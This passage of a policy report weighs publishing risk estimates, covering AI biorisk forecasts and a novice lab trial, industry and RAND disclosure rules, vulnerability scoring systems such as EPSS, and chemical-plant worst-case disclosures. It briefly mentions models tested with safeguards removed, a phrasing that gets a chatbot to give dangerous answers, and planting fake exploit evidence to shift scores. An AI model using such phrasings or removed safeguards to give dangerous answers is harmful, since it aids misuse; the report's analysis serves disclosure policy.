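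The study's charts also show 95 per cent confidence intervals for the median, which indicate how much it might change with a different sample of experts. Individual experts disagreed a great deal, and the intervals do not measure that disagreement.

### A laboratory trial and a second survey

The institute's later survey, reported by Parry, Williams and colleagues in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, covered 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Respondents estimated the probability of a slightly broader outcome than in the first survey, a deliberate or accidental outbreak in 2028 that caused at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median was again 0.3 per cent, but a quarter of respondents put the probability at 0.005 per cent or lower and another quarter at 1 per cent or higher. These two baseline figures differ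 by a factor of 200, far more than the fivefold increase that experts attributed to AI in the first survey.

The survey accompanied a randomised trial by Active Site, a non-profit that tests AI in biology. For eight weeks, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks like those involved in reconstructing a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use several language models, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. In the internet group, 6.6 per cent completed the three core tasks, compared with 5.2 per cent in the AI group.

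The forecasters had expected AI to help much more than it did. Their median predicted success rates were 12 per cent for the internet group and 27 per cent for the AI group. Superforecasters came closest, at 8 and 16 per cent, and virologists were furthest off, at 30 and 40 per cent. But if the groups were about equal in size, only five people succeeded in one and four in the other. With so few successes, a trial like this could easily miss a doubling in the success rate, though it would probably detect a fivefold rise. It also tested the AI of summer 2025, so it is weak evidence about newer systems.

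Three months after the first round, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, after learning the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. They also considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial with newer AI. Their median estimate would be 0.7 per cent if a quarter of the AI group succeeded, compared with 5 per cent of the internet group, and 1.3 per cent if half the AI group succeeded. Laboratory success could therefore rise fivefold while the estimated risk only about doubled, presumably because few people want to cause an epidemic and those who do need more than laboratory skill.

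The answers were also much closer together in the second round, which Parry and colleagues interpret as growing consensus. But respondents had seen one another's forecasts as well as the trial's results, so some may have moved towards the group rather than the evidence.

In the only two predictions that anyone has been able to check, AI passed the virology test sooner than forecasters expected and helped novices in a laboratory less than they expected. Both errors could be identified because the forecasters had given numbers in advance, and neither check required publishing anything hazardous. This is good evidence for publishing aggregate forecasts. Checking the probability of an epidemic is much harder, because a decade without one is the most likely outcome whether the yearly risk is 0.3 per cent (a 97 per cent chance of no epidemic) or 1.5 per cent (86 per cent).

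### A model with public parameters

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) presents a model he built at GovAI of epidemics that individuals or very small groups cause on purpose. It has six factors, from the number of people with relevant training to the number of deaths if an outbreak takes hold. He published a total and his estimate for each factor, and readers can enter their own estimates in an online calculator.

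Righetti puts the current annual probability at 0.15 per cent, with a 90 per cent range from 0.02 to 1.4 per cent. If AI substantially helped with both laboratory work and planning, and nobody took further precautions, the probability would rise to 1.0 per cent, with a range from 0.15 to 13 per cent. Expected deaths would rise from about 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates, with medians of 0.1 and 0.6 per cent.

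These results look consistent with those of the Forecasting Research Institute, but the two projects are not independent. The institute helped run Righetti's survey, and his reviewers commented on a report that already contained his answers. The projects also estimate different outcomes, since his model excludes laboratory accidents and attacks by states.

One small benefit of publishing the whole report is that readers can notice a discrepancy they would have no reason to suspect from the summary alone. GovAI's web page for the report describes a rise from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent as the author's conclusion, but in the report those figures are the reviewers' medians, and the author's own estimates are 0.15 and 1.0 per cent.

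### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

Risk estimates of this kind depend on tests that AI companies run on their own systems. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that develop advanced AI, proposed rules for reporting those tests in March 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* divides the information among three audiences:

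| Audience | What it receives |
|---|---|
| The public | The research question, general methods, the participants' backgrounds, the models tested, harmless sample tasks, main findings and limitations |
| Trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other AI developers | Full threat models, detailed methods and interpretation, and an outline of how testers enhanced the model's abilities |
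| Parties responsible for dealing with the risk, such as the model's developer or a security agency | Specific weaknesses in the model, training data and private test questions |

A threat model describes who might attack, by what route and with what result, so it corresponds roughly to the structure of a risk model. The specialists at Jackson and colleagues' workshop thought a model's structure was often safer to share than its parameters. The Forum's proposal nearly reverses this, because the public may learn a system's overall risk level but not the full threat model. The difference makes sense because a diagram of a ransomware attack repeats what is in public catalogues, while a sufficiently detailed diagram of a biological attack would be a plan for carrying one out.

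The tiers also depend on the test results. For instance, the name of the tested model is normally public, but the Forum would withhold it if the results pointed to a weakness that could significantly increase the danger. If a system crosses a capability threshold, researchers may publish little beyond its risk level. If they claim that a system lacks a dangerous ability, some experts want them to publish more than usual, because there is less to hide and outsiders need to be able to test the claim.

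Publishing full reports of harmless results but only very short reports of dangerous ones is a sensible precaution against misuse, but it makes claims of danger harder to check than claims of safety. A company could announce that its model was dangerously capable, perhaps to impress investors or to argue for rules that burden its competitors, and the public would have to take its word for it. The practice may also reveal some of what it is meant to hide, because readers who know the rule can guess that a very short report means a dangerous result.

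Some of the restrictions also serve commercial interests. The Forum's reasons for keeping training data private include trade secrets as well as misuse, and an outsider cannot tell which reason decided a particular case. Its experts also disagreed about whether to publish the techniques testers use to get the best performance out of a model. Many favored publication, because a model can look safer than it is when testers make little effort to draw out its abilities. The Forum put these techniques in the middle tier because there was no consensus.

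### RAND's forms and risk grid

The Forum sorts information by type, while RAND's Meselson Center, which studies biological threats, reviews each project separately. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) sets out the review procedure.

Before a project starts, its lead researcher answers a ten-question form about what hazardous information the work might produce, who could misuse it, and what benefits the world would lose without the project. If the project goes ahead, the researcher completes a longer form within eight weeks or by the project's midpoint, whichever comes first. The team reviews both forms before publication, in case the work has produced something unexpected.

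The longer form includes four questions about the likelihood of harm and four about its consequences, each scored from 1 to 5. The team averages each set, converts the averages into two overall scores, and finds the risk level on a five-by-five grid. For example, a project that scores 3 for likelihood and 2 for consequences is an intermediate risk. RAND would publish the results of such a project but leave out hazardous details such as the methods or sensitive data. Low-risk work needs no restrictions. For high-risk work, RAND would do the research but share the results only with people who need them, and for critical risks it would not do the research. RAND's managers make the final decision, weighing benefits as well as the scores. In difficult cases they can consult a board that includes outside experts.

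The grid is weakest for rare disasters. Atanda and colleagues point out that probabilities of 0.01 and 1 per cent get the same score. For an event that would kill a million people, those probabilities mean 100 and 10,000 expected deaths. The Forecasting Research Institute's figures of 0.3 and 1.5 per cent would also both score 1, so the grid would not show the increase that worries the experts. RAND advises its staff to judge such cases individually and, if necessary, to calculate the expected harm directly.

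Another weakness is that the first assessment comes from the person who most wants to do the project. Researchers who answer "no" to the first question can skip most of the form if a manager agrees. RAND tried the questions on invented scenarios and some of its own projects, but Atanda and colleagues do not report testing whether two teams would score the same project alike.

### The unilateralist's curse

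Even a perfect procedure at RAND would not bind anyone else who made the same discovery. Biologists sometimes make dangerous discoveries in parallel. In 2011, for example, scientists in the United States and the Netherlands independently engineered mutant bird flu viruses.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, analyse situations in which any member of a group can take a step that affects everyone. They show that if each member relies on their own judgement, somebody will take the step more often than is best, even if they all want only the common good. Suppose that publishing a result would be a mistake, that *n* people have it, and that each would wrongly publish it with probability *p*. If they decide independently, then:

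chance that someone publishes = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If ten people each have a 5 per cent chance of wrongly releasing a result, the chance that all ten keep quiet is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent, so there is about a 40 per cent chance that the result gets out. With 50 people, that chance rises to about 92 per cent.

*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins with a similar effect at auctions, where the winner is the bidder who values the item most and so may well have paid too much. In the same way, the person who publishes a hazardous result tends to be the one who most underestimates the harm.

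The formula assumes that people make mistakes independently, which specialists rarely do because they read the same papers and follow the same guidelines. If all ten always made the same choice, the chance of publication would be 5 per cent. If half of each person's risk of error came from a mistake that all ten shared, it would be about 25 per cent. A colleague's objection may also stop someone who would have published if they had decided alone. But scientists who know that nine others have the same result may hurry to publish first, in which case *p* rises with *n* and 40 per cent is too low.

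Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which would discourage people from acting alone in these situations. They might first discuss the decision with the others, put it to a vote, or defer to what most of the group thinks. If the group set a high bar for publication, cautious people would have something close to a veto, and the principle does not specify how high the bar should be.

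The unilateralist's curse argument also assumes that publication is a mistake. If publication would be beneficial and most of the group is too timid, having many people who can each decide to publish makes it more likely that someone will. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes this argument, and quotes Bostrom and colleagues' admission that history does not clearly support their principle of conformity. The case for conformity is strongest where a mistake would be both terrible and irreversible. That may be true of publishing a method for making a pathogen, but it is much harder to believe of publishing a median forecast, which the forecasters can revise the following year.

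### When outsiders cannot check

The usual objection to keeping risk models secret is that secrecy also hides their mistakes. The AI 2027 program never used one of its fitted curves, and this went unnoticed until an outsider with access to the code found it. A similar fault in a secret model of biological attacks could lead officials to overestimate or underestimate the risk for years. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of research on whether AI increases biological risk, found that existing studies were often speculative or had immature and insufficiently transparent methods. The field's youth may partly explain this, but readers have little basis for judging an alarming result if they can't see how researchers reached it.

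People who favour restrictions have three main replies. One is that publishers can show the details to vetted reviewers. If ten reviewers each have an independent 30 per cent chance of noticing an error, there is a 97 per cent chance that at least one will notice it. This is the same formula as for the unilateralist's curse, but here the high probability helps the publisher. The independence assumption is just as doubtful here, because the people who pass vetting often have similar training and connections. Adding reviewers also makes leaks more likely. If 50 reviewers each have a 1 per cent chance of leaking something, the chance of a leak is again about 40 per cent. An expert who advised RAND warned that it is very difficult to control information after giving it to a government, even on a need-to-know basis.

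Righetti's eleven reviewers show that a small group can put its own numbers into a model and reach a useful conclusion. Official review has a less encouraging record. Atanda and colleagues cite criticism of the US government's biosecurity advisory board, which was supposed to help researchers with difficult cases on request. Researchers and agencies have rarely consulted it, and it stopped offering this help after the controversy over the bird flu experiments.

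Another reply is to publish the methods and keep only the hazardous results private. The Active Site trial supports this approach because its size, design and success rates are public, so anyone can work out that it might have missed a modest benefit from AI. This kind of study has done more than any survey to test experts' beliefs about AI and laboratory work, yet the Forum's tiers would restrict its detailed methods to trusted networks or keep them wholly private.

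Delayed release is the third option. The Forum suggests that developers could share a specific weakness more widely once they have fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months. This makes sense for a fault that a developer can repair. It does not work for a model whose weights are already public, because people can keep using the old copy, or for a biological fact, which will be just as dangerous in a year. Delay is also a problem for reviewers, because the company may have replaced the model by the time they see the evidence.

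There is some evidence that terrorists read scientific publications. Atanda and colleagues describe how al-Qaeda's deputy leader started an anthrax programme after studying Western biomedical literature. The group set up a basic laboratory but never carried out an attack. The case supports caution about publishing laboratory methods, though it also suggests that published methods alone were not enough. It provides no evidence that a yearly probability estimate, or a broad model like Righetti's, would have helped the group.

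RAND recommends that organisations consider publishing anonymised summaries of their disclosure decisions, or at least the totals. Outsiders could then see how often an organisation withholds its work and question it if it nearly always does, though they still could not judge whether any single decision was right.

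## Public databases and scores for software vulnerabilities

Software security takes almost the opposite approach to biosecurity. For more than 25 years, specialists have published lists of vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that attackers can exploit. Since 2021 they have also published daily estimates of which flaws attackers will use next. Criminals can read these estimates too. Unlike most AI risk models, the estimates are tested against real events every month.

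### Naming, rating and predicting

Four public systems provide different information about software vulnerabilities. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme gives each flaw a unique name, such as CVE-2020-19909, so that everyone knows which flaw a warning refers to. MITRE, an American non-profit, runs the programme under a contract with CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity from 0 to 10, based on how hard a flaw is to exploit and how much harm exploiting it would cause. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that somebody will exploit a flaw within 30 days. CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue lists flaws that attackers are already using.

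A severe flaw is not necessarily a likely target. The SANS Internet Storm Center says, for example, that a flaw rated 9.8 in obscure software is less dangerous in practice than one rated 6.5 that ransomware gangs are using. According to Trend Micro's *Making sense of the vulnpocalypse* (2026), attackers have been seen using only about 5 per cent of published flaws.

The KEV catalogue has the most direct effect on what people do. In June 2026 CISA (2026) ordered federal agencies to prioritise fixes by KEV status, the exposure of the affected machine, how easily an attack can be automated, and its technical impact. In October it added two flaws in the PHP programming language to the catalogue and gave agencies three days to deal with them. MeriTalk's *CISA Sets Oct. 29 Deadline for Federal Agencies* notes that the security company CrowdStrike had seen only probing and failed attempts a few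 days earlier. CISA may have had better evidence, but an outsider can't tell from this how successful an attack must be before a flaw counts as "exploited".

EPSS has become more accurate but harder for outsiders to inspect. According to Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4*, the first version had 16 variables and could run in a spreadsheet, while the second had more than 1,000 and used machine learning. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) reports that FIRST, the international association of security teams behind EPSS, publishes the scores and describes the general method but does not share the data, model or code. The inputs include the age of a flaw, its severity rating, online mentions and published exploit code.

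### Choosing what to fix

Suppose a company has eight flaws in its software and cannot fix them all this month. The last column shows what happened afterwards, which the company could not have known when it chose which flaws to fix.

| Flaw | CVSS severity | EPSS probability | In KEV catalogue | Exploited within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.8 | 2% | No | No |
| B | 9.1 | 70% | Yes | Yes |
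| C | 8.8 | 1% | No | No |
| D | 8.1 | 40% | No | No |
| E | 7.5 | 6% | No | No |
| F | 6.5 | 55% | No | Yes |
| G | 5.3 | 4% | No | Yes |
| H | 4.3 | 1% | No | No |

The original paper, *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019), judges a strategy by two measures:

coverage = exploited flaws that the strategy fixes ÷ all exploited flaws

efficiency = exploited flaws that the strategy fixes ÷ all flaws that it fixes

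If the company fixes everything with a severity of 7 or more, it fixes five flaws but only one of the three that attackers use. Its coverage is 33 per cent and its efficiency 20 per cent. If it fixes everything with an EPSS probability of at least 10 per cent, it fixes three flaws, two of which attackers use, so both measures are 67 per cent. Lowering the cut-off to 4 per cent raises coverage to 100 per cent, but efficiency falls to 60 per cent because the company also fixes E. If it fixes only the flaws in the KEV catalogue, its efficiency is 100 per cent, but it misses F and G.

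*Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023) tested the third version of the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) on real data. Fixing every flaw with a severity of 7 or more covered about 82 per cent of the exploited ones, but required fixing 58.1 per cent of all flaws. Using EPSS to choose which flaws to fix achieved the same coverage with 7.3 per cent, about an eighth as many.

A score of 70 per cent means that someone, somewhere, will probably exploit the flaw, not that this company has a 70 per cent chance of an attack. EPSS leaves out a company's own defences and the damage an attack would do, so if D affects the payroll system and F affects the canteen menu, the company might sensibly fix D first. Readers can also confuse the probability with the percentile, which GitHub (2024) displays beside it. The percentile only shows how a flaw ranks against others, and since attackers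 ignore most flaws, one can rank fairly high and still be very unlikely to be exploited.

The fifth version of EPSS came out in June 2026 and scores more than 318,000 flaws. *EPSS V5 Is Here*, by Empirical Security, the company that builds the model, reports a score of 0.633 for ranking exploited flaws above harmless ones, up from 0.514 for the previous version. A perfect model would score 1 and random guessing about 0.025. The company tested its own product, but anyone can download the scores for past days, so a researcher with independent records of attacks could check them without seeing the code. When a model makes frequent predictions about observable events, publishing the predictions alone can be enough for others to validate it.

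Records of attacks, like records of AI incidents, are incomplete. Hurley (2025) reports that the security firm VulnCheck counted 768 flaws publicly reported as exploited in 2024, up 20 per cent, but attributed the increase to more organisations sharing information. A flaw that a spy agency secretly uses against a few victims may never appear in the data, and a low EPSS score for that flaw would then be wrongly counted as correct.

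### Whether disclosure increases attacks

Researchers have studied the effect of publishing software flaws for about twenty years. *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) used honeypots, which are decoy computers that exist to attract attacks, to compare three kinds of flaw. These were secret flaws, published flaws without a patch (a software update that removes the flaw), and published flaws with one. On average, the patched flaws attracted the most attacks. But after the researchers allowed for timing, they found that a patch for an already public flaw reduced attacks, while a patch for a secret flaw caused a spike that then faded.

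The spike makes sense because a patch discloses the vulnerability to attackers, who can compare the old program with the new one and see what changed. But honeypots count attempted attacks, and an attempt against a patched machine does no harm, so attacks could increase while the damage fell.

*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) compares two ways of disclosing a software flaw. Under full disclosure, the finder tells everyone at once. Under limited disclosure, the details first go to a smaller group that can prepare a defence. Using records of attacks on companies' networks, the study found that full disclosure made attacks start sooner and reach more of the potential targets, but did not change their total volume. The effect was stronger when many flaws were disclosed at the same time, perhaps because attackers took advantage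 of overworked defenders. People who choose full disclosure may find different kinds of flaws from people who don't, so some of the difference could come from the flaws rather than from how they were disclosed.

*Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitraş, 2012) used data from 11 million computers running Symantec's security software to identify 18 flaws that attackers had used before anyone disclosed them, for an average of 312 days. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by as much as 100,000 times. That maximum was not typical, and it started from a tiny base because attackers usually save secret flaws for a few valuable targets. The study had no comparison group of similar flaws that stayed secret. It also shows the harm of secrecy, since victims had no patch or warning for most of a year.

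Together, the studies make a good case that publishing details of a flaw helps attackers move faster, at least for a while. They don't show that society would be safer if nobody published flaws, because none of them could observe a world without disclosure, and none measured how many successful attacks disclosure prevented. The evidence favours telling the software's maker first and the public once there is a patch, as many researchers already do.

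### Faster attacks and more flaws

Defenders often have little time once a flaw becomes public. Of the 159 flaws that VulnCheck counted as exploited in the first quarter of 2025, attackers exploited 45 (28.3 per cent) within a day of disclosure, according to Energy Central's *159 CVEs Exploited in Q1 2025*. About 12,000 flaws were disclosed each quarter that year. Attacks on some of the 45 had presumably begun before disclosure, and so were not caused by it.

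Tenable's *Cyber risk lurks in the vulnerability disclosure gaps* looked at an earlier step, the publication of code that shows how to exploit a flaw. Only 2.6 per cent of the flaws named between January 2024 and September 2025 had such code, but more than half of those had it within a week. Flaws took an average of 15 days to appear in the US National Vulnerability Database, on which many scanning tools rely. Tenable sells security products, so it benefits from making the official database look slow.

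AI has increased the number of flaws that people find. ITPro's *CISA's CVE program shake-up* (2026) gives a forecast of 96,000 flaws for 2026, about twice the previous year's total, and says AI-assisted research is driving the growth. Empirical Security counted 1,408 flaws in one of Microsoft's monthly updates in 2026, compared with 1,244 in all of 2025.

The evidence that AI has increased attacks is much weaker. Rapid7 (2026) counted 8,539 new flaws of high or critical severity in the second quarter of 2026, double the figure a year earlier, but the number of newly exploited flaws stayed at around 40. Google's counts of flaws that attackers used before a patch existed also show no upward trend. ProjectDiscovery's *The vulnerability curve bent with the AI curve* (2026) gives the annual counts as 106, 63, 98, 75 and 90 for 2021 to 2025, with 2026 on course for about 88.

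These counts do not measure speed, and attackers may still exploit the flaws from 2026 later. They also exclude attacks that nobody detects. CISA warned in its June directive only that AI "may" shorten the time between a patch and an attack. This is plausible, because an AI system that can find a flaw should also be good at working out what a patch has changed. If Mitra and Ransbotham were right about busy periods, the large number of disclosures could help attackers even if AI did not help them directly.

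### The flaw and its score

Attackers learn from a published flaw that a way in exists, and its EPSS score adds an estimate of how likely other people are to use it. The three disclosure studies examined the effect of the flaw becoming known, so they cannot show whether publishing EPSS scores makes security better or worse.

EPSS scores may give attackers little new information. They are based mainly on signs that attackers are already interested in a flaw, such as working exploit code, so a high score mostly reflects criminals' own behaviour. A low score could be more useful to them. If defenders all ignore flaws that score below 10 per cent, an attacker could choose one at 4 per cent and expect to find many machines unpatched. The scores change daily, so heavy exploitation should eventually raise the flaw's score, but an attacker with only a few targets might escape notice.

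The release of the scoring system's fifth version on 15 June 2026 would allow a reasonable test of whether the scores influence attackers. Some flaws must have received quite different scores that day although the flaws themselves had not changed. A researcher could compare attempted attacks on those flaws with attempts on similar flaws whose scores stayed the same. Counting successful break-ins would be less informative, because defenders read the scores too.

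Until someone does this, EPSS is only modest evidence that publishing risk estimates is safe. Microsoft, Amazon, Google and many other companies have built the scores into their products. No clear case of harm from the scores is known, although such cases would be hard to detect.

### How entries get checked

Most CVE names come from "numbering authorities", organisations that can assign names within an agreed area. Many are software companies that cover their own products. Anyone who thinks an entry is wrong can complain to the authority that issued it and, if that fails, to the organisations above it, up to MITRE and CISA. An entry may then be corrected, rejected or marked as disputed. A rejected name stays on the list with an explanation, so nobody can reuse it.

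Vulnerability databases can overstate a bug's severity, as happened with CVE-2020-19909. This entry, published in 2023, described a flaw in curl, a free program that billions of devices use to transfer data. The developers had fixed the bug in 2019, and all it could do was make curl retry a download sooner than the user had asked. The National Vulnerability Database gave it a severity of 9.8. After Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, objected publicly, the database cut the rating to 3.3, and MITRE marked the entry as disputed but did not reject it. The curl project later became a numbering authority, which protects it from outsiders' mistakes but also gives its developers more say over what counts as a flaw in their own work.

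NIST, the US standards institute, runs the National Vulnerability Database. Its analysts used to provide a second check on every CVE entry, "enriching" it with details such as a severity score and a list of affected products. NIST (2026) reports that submissions rose by 263 per cent between 2020 and 2025. Its staff enriched nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45 per cent more than in any earlier year, but could not clear a backlog that had built up since early 2024.

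Since 15 April 2026, NIST has given priority to flaws in the KEV catalogue, in software that the federal government uses, and in software that NIST classes as critical. According to ITPro, NIST aims to handle the KEV flaws within one business day. NIST still lists all other flaws but has not scheduled them for analysis. The same applies to the backlog from before March 2026, although users can email NIST to request analysis of a particular entry.

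NIST has also stopped routinely giving its own severity score where the numbering authority has supplied one. Risky Bulletin's *NIST gives up enriching most CVEs* (2026) raises the concern that software companies could manipulate their scores. A company that names and rates flaws in its own products has an obvious reason to understate their severity, and fewer people will now notice if it does. Independent raters can also be wrong, as NIST was in the earlier curl case, where the developers were right. It would be better to have both ratings, so that readers could look more closely at flaws where the two differ widely.

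Some entries are late or barely usable. A "reserved but public" name already appears in public, for example in a company's security notice, but has no record in the official list. Empirical Security found at least 1,983 such names on 5 October 2026. Tom Alrich, who leads a working group on software names, says a large and growing share of new records lack a machine-readable identifier (Starks, 2026, *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*). Without one, a company's scanner may fail to match a flaw to the software it affects, however good the severity score is.

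### Machine-written reports and planted evidence

The curl project paid people who found security flaws in its software, which attracted machine-written reports. In *Death by a thousand slops* (July 2025), Stenberg estimated that about a fifth of that year's submissions were AI "slop", meaning convincing reports of flaws that did not exist. Only about 5 per cent of all submissions identified real flaws. Three or four volunteers each spent at least half an hour on every report, so at that rate the team spent 30 person-hours or more for each real flaw. Stenberg ended the payments in January 2026.

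His figures also imply that about three-quarters of submissions were wrong without being obvious slop, so AI made an existing problem worse. Some AI-assisted reports were useful. In autumn 2025 the researcher Joshua Rogers used AI tools to find a long list of possible faults in curl and checked the output before sending it, and the developers fixed dozens of real bugs as a result. A ban on AI would have kept out his reports along with the slop, whereas ending the payments removed the reason to send in guesses.

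False submissions to a database waste reviewers' time, and false signals can change a score without any review. In December 2024 Ido Ikar of the security company Morphisec tested this on EPSS. He chose an old, little-noticed flaw in an IBM product, posted machine-written messages about it on social media, and put an empty file labelled as an exploit on GitHub. The flaw's estimated probability of exploitation rose from 0.1 to 0.14 per cent, which moved it from the 41st to the 51st percentile.

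The fake activity apparently changed the score, but not enough to affect anyone using a sensible cut-off. The attack was also a single trial on a now outdated version of the model, with no second flaw for comparison. Empirical Security says it has since improved the part of EPSS that recognises exploit code, but it does not report testing it against fakes. A determined attacker could plant far more evidence than Ikar did. They would probably try to raise the scores of many harmless flaws to waste defenders' time, because lowering the score of a dangerous one would mean removing signals that other people had posted.

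### The funding scare of April 2025

All these systems depend on CVE names, and in April 2025 the supply nearly stopped. MITRE warned that its contract to run the program was about to expire. KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025) reported that, according to MITRE, the website would stay up but no new names would be added after 16 April. CISA extended the contract at the last minute. The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE* (2025) reported that the contract was worth $57.8 million and that the extension would last 11 months. Hartman, then CISA's acting head of cybersecurity, insisted that the problem had been contract administration, not funding.

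Open data would not have solved this problem. Anyone could have copied the old list, but its value depends on everyone using the same name for each new flaw. Several groups prepared alternatives. Members of the programme's board set up a CVE Foundation, and The Stack's *CVE board member launches new CVE Foundation after MITRE crisis* describes a decentralised naming system from Luxembourg. VulnCheck reserved blocks of CVE names in case MITRE stopped issuing them. These backups are useful in an emergency, but if they all ran at once, one flaw could get three names.

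The CVE programme's funding is more secure in 2026. The CVE Board's January minutes (2026) record an assurance that there would be no "funding cliff" in March. According to sources in CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026), the programme used to compete for leftover money in CISA's budget but is now a protected item. But MITRE has refused to show the new contract even to a board member who asked for it repeatedly. The board mostly gives advice, and MITRE makes the final decisions.

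Congress may settle some of this by law. A plan reported in 2026 would write CISA's role in the programme into the 2027 defence bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program*). By August, officials were warning that strict rules could make the programme less able to adapt (DiMolfetta, 2026, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*). CISA published a plan for a "Quality Era" in September. Caitlin Condon of VulnCheck told Starks that the programme could already measure many of the plan's suggested signs of success but does not share the results. Because the programme exists to publish flaws in other organisations' work, it could reasonably be expected to publish its own error rates.

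### What carries over to AI risk models

The most important difference between software flaws and AI risks is that a software flaw usually has an owner who can fix it, so a researcher can keep quiet for a few weeks and then publish the problem together with its solution. Some AI weaknesses can be handled this way. For example, if a certain phrasing gets a chatbot to give dangerous answers, the company that runs it can block that phrasing. But waiting does not help when no fix is coming, which is also a limit of the Frontier Model Forum's idea of delayed release. The publisher then has to decide whether the information is useful enough to defenders in other ways to justify publishing it.

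SaferAI's ransomware model falls between these cases. It comes with no patch, but a company can respond by dividing up its network or training its staff. These measures take months and only reduce the risk, whereas a patch can fix a flaw in an afternoon. The disclosure studies therefore probably make publication look better than it would be for an AI risk with no quick remedy. However, they concern specific flaws in named products, which are much more useful to an attacker than SaferAI's averages.

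EPSS also gets far better feedback than any AI risk model. It makes hundreds of thousands of predictions, and most can be checked within a month, so an error in its formula will show up as poor predictions even if nobody outside the company reads the code. Decades might pass before a single event occurs that is relevant to Righetti's model of bioterrorism. Reviewers therefore have to find errors in AI risk models by inspecting them, which makes keeping the structure and parameters secret more harmful for these models than for EPSS.

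The separation between naming, severity, likelihood and confirmed use would be easier to copy. The MIT repository and the AI Incident Database already supply names and confirmed cases, but AI risks overlap more than software flaws do, so two modellers may use one name for different things. Coverage and efficiency could also be useful measures where outcomes are frequent. For instance, a bank could check what share of its AI-related fraud losses came from scenarios that a risk model had prioritised, and how much it had spent on scenarios that never occurred.

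## Worst-case accident estimates for US chemical plants

Moving a tank of chlorine away from a city is harder than patching a software flaw, which a company can usually do within weeks. In the 1990s the US government required about 15,000 industrial sites to estimate how many people a serious chemical release could reach, and it planned to put the estimates online. After the FBI objected, the government settled on a compromise in which people can read the estimates in person but cannot photocopy them or take them away.

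### What the plants had to estimate

Under the Clean Air Act, sites that hold large quantities of extremely hazardous chemicals must send the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) a risk management plan. The plan contains an "off-site consequence analysis" of hypothetical accidents, including a worst case. The company works out how far the chemical could travel before it became too dilute to cause serious harm. It then estimates how many people live within that distance and lists the schools, parks and other sensitive places there.

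If a gas could stay dangerous up to three miles from the plant, for example, the "vulnerable zone" would be a circle with a three-mile radius. The wind would carry the gas over only part of that circle, so the number of people living in it is not a forecast of casualties. The analysis also gives no probability, so it covers only two of the three parts of Kaplan and Garrick's definition of risk.

The EPA wanted the plans public because it thought regulation alone would not make plants safe, and that informed neighbours would press companies to reduce the danger. According to the Department of Justice and EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2000), the EPA had designed an electronic form that could go straight onto the internet. The FBI and other security agencies warned that people anywhere in the world could then search anonymously for American plants to attack. The EPA responded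 by posting the plans without the off-site estimates, but anyone could still request the whole database under the Freedom of Information Act and post it themselves.

### The 1999 Act and the reading rooms

In August 1999 the U.S. Congress passed the *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (1999), which exempted the estimates from freedom-of-information requests for at least a year. In that time the government had to assess the dangers and benefits of publication and write permanent rules, which it issued one day before the deadline.

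| Who | What they could see under the 2000 rule | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone online | The rest of each plan, the plant's safety systems, and whether a given address might be in a vulnerable zone | None |
| Visitors to a federal reading room | Full estimates for any ten plants a month, plus all plants that could affect the area where they live or work | Photo ID and a signature; notes but no copies |
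| Visitors to a participating local office | Full estimates for plants that could affect the area | No copies to take away |
| Government officials | Full estimates for official use | May describe the contents but not release the official documents |
| Approved researchers | Full estimates, through a system that the EPA was still designing | Same limits on release as officials |

The 2000 rule lets almost anyone see the sensitive figures but limits each person to ten plants a month, whereas the Frontier Model Forum's tiers for biological tests mainly restrict types of information. The agencies chose ten because 82 per cent of the counties with regulated plants had no more than ten. One person would need 125 years to read the estimates for 15,000 plants. A hundred volunteers could do it in 15 months, because the limit applies to individuals and the Act did not let the agencies apply it to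 organisations.

Each volunteer would have to show identification, which the agencies expected to deter criminals, who usually avoid such contact. The agencies tolerated handwritten notes because these take a long time to turn into a database and lack the authority of a government document. Companies could also publish their own estimates, and about 1,000 had told the EPA that they had done so without restriction.

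Officials who deliberately released the documents unlawfully could face prosecution. Some state and local emergency planners, whom the rule was supposed to help, said they had not requested the estimates because they feared being prosecuted. A national organisation of fire officials strongly opposed a plan to let fire departments volunteer to show the estimates to the public. The final rule still allows fire, police and planning departments to do so.

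### How the agencies weighed danger against benefit

The Department of Justice (2000) found that terrorists were increasingly interested in weapons of mass destruction and that explosives could turn a chemical plant into such a weapon, as attacks in Bosnia had shown. Nobody had managed this in the United States, but the police had stopped two recent plots. The department concluded that the worst-case estimates would help attackers choose a plant and plan for the greatest harm.

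Critics objected that the American criminals in the report had personal knowledge of the sites they targeted. The department replied that the cases at least showed that such people existed. That is true, but someone who already knows a plant has little need for a database, so these cases hardly help answer Congress's question of how much *publication* would increase the danger.

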